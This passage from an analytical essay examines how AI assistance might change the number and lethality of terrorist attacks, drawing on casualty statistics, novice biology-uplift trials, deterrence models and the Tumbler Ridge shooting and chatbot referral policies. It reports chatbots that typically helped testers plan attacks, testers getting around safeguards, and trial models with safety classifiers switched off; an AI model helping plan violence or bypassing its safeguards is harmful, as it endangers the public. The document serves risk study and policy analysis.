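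This is reassuring about the targets themselves, although the measure counts an attack that injures one person the same as one that kills thousands. It also doesn't cover people outside the protected area. When the United States fortified its embassies, assassinations of diplomats seem to have increased, and those deaths would not appear in a study of the buildings. The main danger of protection may therefore be that attackers go elsewhere rather than return to the same place with more force.

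Some evidence points the other way. Armed groups around the world have used suicide attackers more often against well-guarded targets than against easier ones. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, suicide bombings killed or injured an average of 41 people, compared with 14 for other attacks with explosives. Many of the guarded targets were military, though, so this may have little relevance to airports or embassies.

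### Skilled attackers kill more people

Skill seems to matter even in suicide bombing, where the attacker doesn't have to escape. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) found that older and better-educated bombers were less likely to fail and tended to cause more casualties. Their organisations also sent them to more important targets.

The last finding makes the others harder to interpret. If leaders gave their best recruits the most crowded targets, the additional casualties may have come from the choice of target rather than the bombers' skill. Education may also indicate other qualities, such as patience or the ability to pass unnoticed in a city.

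What AI can replace depends on why older bombers caused more casualties. Choosing a target depends largely on information and judgement, and a chatbot can help with both, so an attacker without an organisation might choose more like one with experienced leaders. But if older bombers caused more casualties because they stayed calm when something went wrong, advice given beforehand would do much less to help younger bombers match them.

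The evidence on combat experience is similar to the evidence on education. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad returned to join a plot at home. Plots that included these veterans were more likely to kill someone. The veterans may also have been more committed or had better contacts, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones provide practical knowledge, such as how to use a weapon while someone is trying to stop you, that an attacker can't get from downloaded AI tools.

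AI could therefore raise lethality more in attacks that depend on a good plan than in those that depend on practice, though most attacks need some of both. Laboratory trials are one of the few ways to measure how far advice can replace practice. Researchers have concentrated on biology because a single successful biological attack might kill so many people.

### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

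Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, but a small number kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. A single attack can kill hundreds of times as many people as the average fatal attack, so it can change the average a lot. Human height is not heavy-tailed. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average man, so one unusually tall person can't change the average height of a large group by much.

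Clauset and colleagues found that deaths in the larger attacks roughly follow a power law. For attacks that killed at least 12 people, the pattern was

frequency of attacks with x deaths ∝ x^−2.38

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To find how often attacks reach at least a given size, we add up the frequencies of all larger attacks, which changes the exponent from −2.38 to −1.38. Attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore 10^1.38, or about 24, times rarer. That is a much slower decline than for height. The database had 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, so the curve predicts about 23 attacks with at least 120 deaths and about one with at least 1,200.

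The database lists 2,749 deaths in the September 11 attack on New York. Its planning was extraordinary, but an attack of roughly that size was to be expected from the pattern of smaller ones. September 11 accounted for about 7 percent of all deaths in more than 9,000 fatal attacks. On the fitted curve, the 6 percent of fatal attacks that killed at least 12 people caused about 60 percent of the deaths.

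*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports almost the same exponent, 2.4, for 13,274 fatal attacks from 1968 to 2008. The pattern holds when researchers group attacks by weapon or the target country's level of development, but not when they group them by region or tactic. So it describes terrorism as a whole better than it describes any particular campaign.

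Factors that predict how many attacks a country suffers may be poor predictors of how many people will die in them. Clauset and colleagues used an existing statistical model of terrorist incidents, based on factors such as income, inequality and political institutions, to predict deaths per fatal attack. Almost none of the factors helped, and the model predicted fewer than ten deaths for every attack.

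The number of casualties depends heavily on the weapon. The table, which again uses Clauset and colleagues' data, shows the average number of people killed or injured in attacks with at least one casualty.

| Weapon | Attacks | Average casualties | Most casualties in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 107 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 1,058 |
| Fire | 133 | 16.8 | 1,200 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 5,213 |
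| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 |

On these averages, an attacker who switched from a knife to explosives would harm about eight times as many people. The real difference would probably be smaller, because people who successfully use explosives tend to be more capable to begin with, and the table leaves out bombs that hurt nobody.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, one attack can account for most of the average, as it does in the last row. Nearly all of the casualties from chemical and biological weapons came from the sarin gas attack in Tokyo, and Clauset and colleagues say the recorded figure for that attack is too high. The other 18 attacks average about 11 casualties, fewer than the average for explosives. Nobody can estimate from 19 attacks, most of them small, how many people a successful biological attack would kill.

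### One attack in a thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 attacks a year kill an average of two people each, for a total of 2,000 deaths. The attacker behind one of them then switches to a method that has a 5 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The switch adds 500 expected deaths and removes two, so expected deaths rise by about a quarter even though the number of attacks stays the same.

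The increase would also be very hard to detect. In 95 years out of 100, the new method would fail and the total would fall slightly, to 1,998. Even if one attacker tried the method every year, there would be a 60 percent chance of a decade without a success. Anyone who looked only at such a decade would conclude that the switch had saved 20 lives.

Biological weapons are the usual example of such a method, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. Violent groups have tried to use biological weapons before, with limited success. If they failed partly because they lacked knowledge, AI might slightly raise a very small chance of success, and that could matter more than a large change in the number of stabbings.

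The record of smaller attacks is a poor guide to this risk. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares terrorism to earthquakes. Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes by studying small ones because the same physical processes cause both. The comparison works for bombings if big bombings are much like small ones with more explosives and better planning, but not for a method that requires different skills and kills people in a different way. To assess the risk from such a method, it is more useful to find out whether AI could help people acquire the skills they lack.

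### Can AI turn novices into laboratory workers?

By 2025, AI models had become very good at answering biology questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a model that answers such questions well may still be unable to help a beginner do the lab work.

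Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

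Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. People with AI did better at some simpler work. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also finished this task about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, more people with AI than without it reached the step.

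The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out an effect from AI. The results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and these participants.

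Over time, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. Participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project, and the models they used had the safety classifiers switched off. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and had nobody with experience to ask.

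### Digital work and better models

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Its headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The 57 novices used models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants and the older GPT-4 found at most a mild benefit.

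*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites the difference between the laboratory and computer results as a sign that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This fits Kenney's distinction between knowledge people can write down and skill they gain through practice. But the AI models in the laboratory trial also gave bad advice, so the participants' lack of practice may not have been the main problem.

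Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) looked at one of the harder tasks, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which suggested that inexperience with lab work was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct combination in their final attempt, which puts the success rate for the physical work at up to 41 percent.

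So 27 of the 44 people who seemed to have failed through clumsiness may never have had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models coped badly with poorly written questions. They expect trials with newer models to find a larger benefit. The 41 percent success rate among the 29 people who made the right choices may overstate how well others would do with the same choices, because those 29 were perhaps also better at the rest of the task. Even so, 17 of them failed, so correct advice did not remove the need for skill.

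Some of the same researchers think people put too much faith in that need. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience offers little security because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own years in laboratories, not on an experiment. Their argument does fit one result of the 2025 trial. More than half of the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

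AI companies have begun to test stronger models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon, using only the company's new Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result. It also tested whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

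These trials measure the skill of people willing to follow a study's rules, and an attacker would need more than skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### More attempts or deadlier ones?

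Kempkey and colleagues assessed how AI help with planning would affect each part of their formula for the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The table shows how likely they think each part is to increase.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| As AI advances | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |

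They are less confident about severity because attackers with a plan still have to get materials, build a device and get it past guards. Bomb-making manuals have been easy to find for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. More capable AI agents could weaken some of these barriers by ordering supplies or operating laboratory equipment, but Kempkey and colleagues think agents are least developed at the final stage, carrying out the attack.

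The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 percent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent. The two ratings could be as little as five percentage points apart. They also describe how likely Kempkey and colleagues consider an increase, not how large it would be.

An uncertain increase in severity can raise expected harm as much as a fairly certain increase in attempts and their chance of success. If attempts and the chance of success each rise by 20 percent, expected harm rises by 44 percent. If neither changes but there is a 45 percent chance that severity doubles, expected harm rises by 45 percent. If severity has a heavy-tailed distribution, it could far more than double. Kempkey and colleagues note that the effect on biological terrorism in particular could be larger than their ratings suggest. They cite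 a RAND study from December 2025, which found that AI models could guide users through technical steps in developing biological weapons, although an earlier RAND study had found no significant improvement in planning.

### The attraction of simple methods

Most attackers still choose easy, dependable methods. Europol's figures for 2024, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, include 22 arson attacks, 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings. Many jihadist plotters in Europe have hoped to kill large numbers of people, but few of their attacks have. They also tend to become less ambitious about targets as planning progresses.

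If AI mainly makes simple attacks easier, deaths per attack could fall even as total deaths rise. In the invented example of a group with two kinds of attack, deaths per attack rose from 1.5 to 2.8 when only complex attacks became cheaper, but fell to about 1.2 when the cost of simple attacks fell the most. New attackers with no training would probably lower the average further. Someone who compared only deaths per attack before and after AI could then mistake a rise in total deaths for an improvement.

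Complex plots fail more often partly because they have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, a three-step plot succeeds 73 percent of the time and a ten-step plot succeeds 35 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to be sure of carrying out some attack will choose the simple plot, even if the complex one would kill more people.

AI could weaken this preference. Suppose the simple plot has one planning step and the complex one has five, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 90 to 99 percent. The simple plot would then work 80 percent of the time and the complex one 56 percent. The simple plot would still be more reliable, but AI would have raised its success rate by only a tenth and the complex plot's by more than half.

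The advantage would be much smaller in absolute terms if the complex plot included a physical step that novices almost never get right. If they had a 5 percent chance at that step and everything else stayed the same, AI would raise the overall chance of success from 1.9 to 3.1 percent. Most attackers would still have no reason to try the plot. But if it could kill 10,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would add about 120 expected deaths for each attacker who tried it.

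Some groups would not want to carry out such an attack even if they could. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and indiscriminate killing could turn that population against them. Lone attackers and small cells without a community to answer to have less reason for restraint, but they also have the fewest skills and the least equipment for the physical work.

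## When can defenders restore deterrence?

If AI makes attacks easier, defenders can try to make them less attractive in other ways. Under the entry rule, a person attacks if pV − c − qF is above zero, where p is the chance of success, V the value of success, c the effort, q the chance of arrest and F the severity of the punishment. Suppose a man believes p = 0.5, V = 100, c = 40, q = 0.2 and F = 50. The total is 50 − 40 − 10 = 0, so he is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. If a chatbot halves the effort to 20, the total rises to 20 and he attacks.

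The table shows four ways to bring the sum back to zero.

| Response | New sum |
|---|---|
| Raise the chance of arrest from 20 to 60 percent | 50 − 20 − 30 = 0 |
| Cut the chance of success from 50 to 30 percent | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 |
| Triple the punishment, from 50 to 150 | 50 − 20 − 30 = 0 |
| Raise the chance of arrest to 40 percent and cut the chance of success to 40 percent | 40 − 20 − 20 = 0 |

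Defenders can deter attacks by reducing their chance of success (deterrence by denial), or by making arrest more likely or the penalty harsher (deterrence by punishment). The effect of a harsher penalty depends on the chance of arrest. An attacker who sees a one in five chance of arrest gives any added penalty only a fifth of its full weight. Harsher sentences look like the easiest option because a legislature can pass them with a vote, but the American antiterrorism laws of 1984 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks.

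More arrests may also fail to deter the man. If he valued success at 200, his sum with AI would be 100 − 20 − 50q, which is still positive, at 30, when arrest is certain. Only a lower chance of success or a much harsher punishment would then deter him.

The man acts on his own estimates, so a defence deters him only if he knows about it. If the police secretly cut his chance of success to 30 percent, he will still attack and probably fail. Secret defences can therefore save lives without reducing the number of attempts.

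### Attackers who expect to die

Someone who expects to die in the attack has no reason to care about punishment afterwards. With F at zero, the man's sum was 10 before AI and is 30 with AI. Police can still deter him by stopping enough plots early. Before AI, stopping 20 percent of plots would have lowered his chance of success to 40 percent and his sum to 40 − 40 = 0. With AI, police would have to stop 60 percent, which would lower his chance of success to 20 percent and his sum to 20 − 20 = 0.

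An attacker may fear early arrest more than any other outcome, because he would go to prison without having achieved anything. Early arrest also prevents the attack even if he never considered the risk, which matters for young attackers who don't think that far ahead.

But AI may give the police less time to discover a plot. In the earlier example, faster planning shortened an attack's preparation from 16 weeks to 12. If police have a 5 percent chance of discovering the plot each week, they have a 56 percent chance of finding it within 16 weeks and a 46 percent chance within 12. To get back to 56 percent, they would need a weekly chance of about 6.6 percent.

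### Blocking one method or raising the cost of all of them

Most attackers can choose between several methods, so deterrence depends on the expected net benefit of the best one. Suppose an attacker values a bombing at 20, a shooting at 12 and a knife attack at 5, after accounting for the risk of arrest. If the authorities make bombs impossible to build, he will use a gun, and if they also remove the guns, he will use a knife. Raising the chance of arrest by 40 percentage points for every method would, in this example, lower each value by 20, leaving none above zero.

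Defences against a single method of attack can still save lives, because attackers who can't use bombs may turn to knives, which usually kill fewer people. These defences help least when the replacement is about as deadly as the original or deadlier, as with the kidnappings that followed the introduction of metal detectors.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler distinguish defensive measures, which protect targets, from proactive ones, which go after the attackers. Proactive measures, such as arresting terrorists, infiltrating their groups and destroying their camps, should reduce attacks of every kind.

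The biggest drawback of forceful responses is backlash. Palestinian groups gained recruits after German police killed hostage-takers at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Attacks on Israel rose for a while after its retaliatory raids, and so did attacks on American and British targets after the bombing of Libya. In the entry rule, backlash raises V, which can cancel out a higher risk of arrest.

Countries also have an incentive to leave proactive measures to others. Suppose three countries face the same group, and an operation against it would cost 10 and benefit each of them by 6. The total benefit would be 18, but no country would gain enough to justify paying for the operation alone.

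Defensive measures create the opposite incentive, to spend too much, because they can divert an attack to another target. Suppose an attacker will strike one of two concert halls at random and do 20 of damage, so each hall expects to lose 10. If one hall hires guards for 5, the attacker goes to the other, which now expects to lose 20. If both hire guards, the attacker chooses at random again, and each hall expects to lose 15, including the 5 it spent on guards. Some of this spending would be worthwhile if the guards also made an attack on either hall more likely to fail.

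Any fixed defence may also weaken as attackers learn. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler attribute part of a rise in hijackings between 1978 and 1981 to terrorists finding ways around metal detectors. AI could help attackers learn faster, though ISWAP's attempt to get past a trench shows that learning can still be slow and deadly for them.

Governments can also reward peaceful behaviour, but concessions to one group could persuade others that violence works. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler know of only one empirical study of such policies, which examined Israel.

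### Finding the weakness first

Two models from 2026 give a more exact idea of how much defence is enough in computer security, where attackers and defenders search for the same weaknesses.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this investment and then decides how hard to search for flaws. The attacker profits only if it finds a flaw before the defender does, and only until the defender repairs the system.

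The attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value × search productivity ÷ attack cost

Value is what the attacker gains per month inside the system, search productivity is how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw, and attack cost is the price of a unit of effort. The rule follows because the attacker's first unit of effort is worth about value × search productivity ÷ (discovery rate × repair rate). If that is no more than the attack cost, searching isn't profitable.

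If value is 12, search productivity is 1 and attack cost is 3 (all invented numbers), the threshold is 4. A defender just reaches it by finding flaws at a rate of two a month and repairing any break-in in half a month on average, which is also a rate of two a month. The table shows what happens if AI helps the attacker and the defender does not respond.

| Change for the attacker | Threshold | Defender's discovery × repair | Chance of a break-in |
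|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Attack cost halves | 8 | 4 | 29% |
| Attack cost halves and search productivity doubles | 16 | 4 | 50% |

If the cost of an attack halves, the defender can restore deterrence by doubling either rate or by raising both by about 41 percent. AI could help defenders do this, because they can also use it to search for flaws.

Full deterrence may not be worth the price. If the repair rate is fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender should pay for it only when

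price of discovery ≤ defender's loss × attack cost ÷ (2 × value × search productivity)

where the price is for one more unit of the discovery rate, and the loss is per month of a break-in. Halving the attack cost therefore doubles the amount of protection needed and halves the most that is worth paying for each unit of it. A defender who could once afford to deter every attacker may do better to accept some break-ins.

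The race to discover a weakness carries over fairly well to physical attacks, since police and plotters also race each other. Repair carries over less well, because a company can limit the damage from a computer break-in by ending it quickly, but most of the harm from a bomb happens at once. Police can still limit the harm from a siege or a shooting by cutting it short, and in a campaign they can prevent the next attack by catching the attackers.

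For a bombing, the same reasoning with a one-off gain leaves only discovery:

discovery rate ≥ value × search productivity ÷ attack cost

If planning costs half as much, police have to find plots twice as fast. This is a rough guide at best, because the model assumes that attackers know how good the defences are and commit all their effort in advance. It also leaves out punishment, which matters to attackers who hope to escape.

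### Sharing warnings between targets

A defender with many targets has to protect all of them, while an attacker needs only one. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, examines when this gives the attacker an advantage. The model compares how much one more unit of AI investment would help each side, starting from a point where neither has invested. Above 1, the comparison favours the attacker. If the defender has a fixed capacity to examine warnings and must divide it among all the targets, then

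attacker's advantage = b × targets ÷ (1 + sharing × (targets − 1))

Here b is the advantage with a single target. Sharing ranges from 0, when a warning at one target gives no information about the others, to 1, when it is as useful at every other target as at the first. The table uses b = 0.5, which favours the defender.

| Targets | No sharing | Sharing = 0.1 | Sharing = 0.5 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
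| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, the number of targets no longer matters. In this example, the defender keeps the advantage even with half sharing. If software can examine any number of warnings with few extra resources, having many targets is not a handicap even without sharing.

The formula applies to one organisation with many systems. Bono also argues, without a formal derivation, that separate organisations will spend too much on private defences, which divert attackers to other targets, and too little on sharing warnings, which helps everyone. The concert halls would have done better to spend some of their guard money on a shared warning system.

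Defences also lose effectiveness as attackers adapt to them, which is the problem Bono's title refers to. The more a defender has invested in a defence, the more an attacker gains by learning to get around it. Sharing information doesn't remove this problem, but it lets other targets learn from the first one that notices a new technique.

Warnings about physical attacks are harder to combine. A chatbot company, a concert hall and a shop that sold a chemical each see different signs, and none may look alarming alone. Someone has to connect them, and the channels used to share warnings can also spread mistaken suspicions. In Iraq, the mobile phone network helped because residents could report insurgents to an army that was able to act.

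Bono shows that good information sharing can push attackers towards simpler and less powerful attacks, because complex plots leave more traces to connect. Attackers with a great deal to gain simplify their methods instead of giving up. For terrorism, this change of form would save lives, since a plot that needs materials and accomplices leaves more clues than a knife attack and is usually deadlier.

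Cheaper attacks also threaten targets that attackers used to mostly ignore. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies with weak computer security have been safe mainly because attacking them took too much skilled labour for the likely reward. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. If AI does the labour, these companies become worth attacking, and they tend to invest in security only after an attack.

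Schools and small public events also have little protection, but they are only partly comparable to badly protected companies. Many criminals would like to rob such a company, but few people want to attack a school or public event, however easy it would be.

### Places where many attackers can be stopped

No government can guard every crowd. It may do better to watch a few points that many attackers have to pass through.

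| Shared point | Who has to pass through it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised AI services | Attackers who want advice from the best models | Other models, or doing without AI |
| Sales of dangerous materials | People who make bombs or chemical weapons | Knives, vehicles and guns |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Some people who try to make a biological weapon | Suppliers that don't check their orders |
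| Chat records | Attackers who confide in a monitored service | Attackers who stay silent or use other tools |

Controls on materials remain useful however good AI advice becomes. The European Union, for example, restricts public sales of certain chemicals that can be used in explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Many DNA manufacturers check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and try to verify customers' identities. Such controls only protect against particular methods of attack, though these include some of the deadliest.

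AI services are a more general checkpoint because people can ask them about any method, but the checkpoint works only if most services take part. *Killer Apps*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that eight of the ten chatbots it tested with CNN typically helped, so anyone who tried three of them would have found at least one that did. Testers have also found ways around the safeguards on stricter services.

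An AI model's refusal to help makes planning an attack harder, which restores some of c, while chat records can lead police to the attacker, which raises q and may stop the plot. A company can do both by refusing to help and alerting the police. In 2025, OpenAI found a worrying account and closed it, but did not alert the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before killing herself, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

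OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a letter to the Canadian government from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found a violation of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for telling the police.

Edelson, a law firm that has criticised OpenAI's conduct in the case, reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT activity and some wanted to contact the police. The firm adds that OpenAI defended its caution by saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's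 *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Closing the user's account did little to deter an attack. It made advice slightly harder to get but did not make arrest more likely. The user also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name.

We don't know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months to speak to her, but they might have found too little to act on. We also can't judge the original decision without knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and led to nothing. The case does show that even when automated detection works, it can be useless if the people who review the results set the threshold too high.

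### What companies and governments changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria for police referrals several months before the letter. Its reviewers no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new rules they would have referred the June 2025 account. This timing suggests that the criteria changed before the shooting, yet the account stayed unreported. Reviewing old cases whenever the criteria change would close this gap with little effort.

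OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. DW reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) requires an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others for a referral.

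Referrals have since led to arrests. In May 2026, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which draws on the Palm Beach Post. OpenAI's system flagged the chats, and reviewers sent them to the FBI. The FBI passed them on, and local police arrested him about six days later. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that the woman did not know about the threats, so she could not have reported them herself. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida case, in which a woman faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

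OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). At the end of October, the company announced further limits. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including details they could find elsewhere, and will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no violent intent.

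Limits on the information ChatGPT gives about past attacks may matter most for imitators. A teenager who wants to copy a famous killer may care more about the killer's story than about technical advice. If ChatGPT gives less of that story, an attack may seem less attractive, whatever method the teenager has in mind.

OpenAI's figure of over 200 law enforcement referrals is hard to interpret because the company gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It would also help to know how many referrals led police to a real plot and how many involved people who posed no danger. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on violence in early 2027.

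Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have emergency measures for crises, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting police and publish how often they use them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. The published counts would provide some of the missing numbers. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

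### False alarms and privacy

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate detection system will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. If the software flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, it will flag 450 planners and about 500,000 harmless people. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

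Human review can improve this a great deal. If reviewers passed on 90 percent of the real cases and one in 1,000 of the false ones, police would receive 405 real reports and 500 false ones. But police would still visit 500 innocent families, and 95 planners would go unreported. Reviewers can find more planners by lowering the threshold, but that also sends police to more innocent people.

Subrahmanian warns that officials may also trust a computer's judgement too much, even when the evidence is weak. Police who know that only about half of the reports are real can begin with a conversation. If they treat every report as proof, false alarms will do much more harm.

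US law lets companies hand over users' messages in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for when they should, according to 虎嗅网. Each company therefore largely decides for itself. The site compares this to the Tarasoff case, in which a California court held that therapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten. Unlike a therapist, who usually knows the patient, a reviewer at an AI company sees only text.

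Canada's proposal has drawn privacy objections. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would give companies strong reasons to put compliance first. Such a company might over-report, since it would be fined for missing an attacker but perhaps not for a false alarm. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

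Surveillance can also make someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts stop talking about them, because the police might hear. Then nobody has a chance to calm them down. People seriously planning an attack have even more reason to keep quiet.

### Models that nobody supervises

Driving attackers away from a chatbot would still be useful if they had no other AI to use. In the first example, AI cut the man's effort from 40 to 20. If he avoids the chatbot because he fears a report to the police, his effort goes back to 40 and his sum to zero, so monitoring has cancelled the effect of AI even though nobody has read anything he wrote.

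An open-weight model changes this calculation. Suppose it is a little less helpful than the monitored service and harder to set up, so the attacker's effort comes to 25. His net gain is 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so he attacks. If the chance of arrest on the monitored service is 60 percent, he prefers the open model, and stricter monitoring strengthens that preference. His net gain would return to zero only if the open model saved him no effort.

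Subrahmanian reports that on May 26, 2026, the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models for anyone to download. Many come from independent developers who have little incentive to add safeguards. Most of the models are probably useless to an attacker, so their number matters less than how good the best ones are. Subrahmanian thinks the most recent are not far behind the large companies' models.

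Majumdar and Chavan's model helps explain why open models are a special problem. They assume that the defender can repair each weakness and that the repair lasts. A company can correct its chatbot for every user at once, but it can't correct copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The repair rate for those copies is effectively zero, so the defender can't reach the threshold, however much it searches for weaknesses.

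Some attackers remain easy to stop even when open models are available. Many of the people in the known cases typed their plans into ordinary commercial AI services, either because they didn't think about the risk or because they wanted someone to talk to. Monitoring can catch these people, but defenders will need to stop more careful attackers later, when they buy materials, practise or tell a friend.

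### How much could safeguards reduce the biological risk?

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and if safeguards were then introduced. The last column is calculated from their median estimates, assuming the risk stays the same every year.

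| Situation | Median estimate per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | 0.3% | 3% |
| With the AI capability | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the capability, safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts thus expected safeguards to remove nearly all of the additional risk. Most had thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but in tests, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by the spring of 2025. By their estimates, the risk had therefore already risen, although screening was not yet compulsory.

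These numbers are expert judgements about an event with almost no precedent, and the experts disagreed widely. The experts were also judging what a test score would mean for real attackers. In the laboratory trial later that year, novices gained little from using models of that generation.

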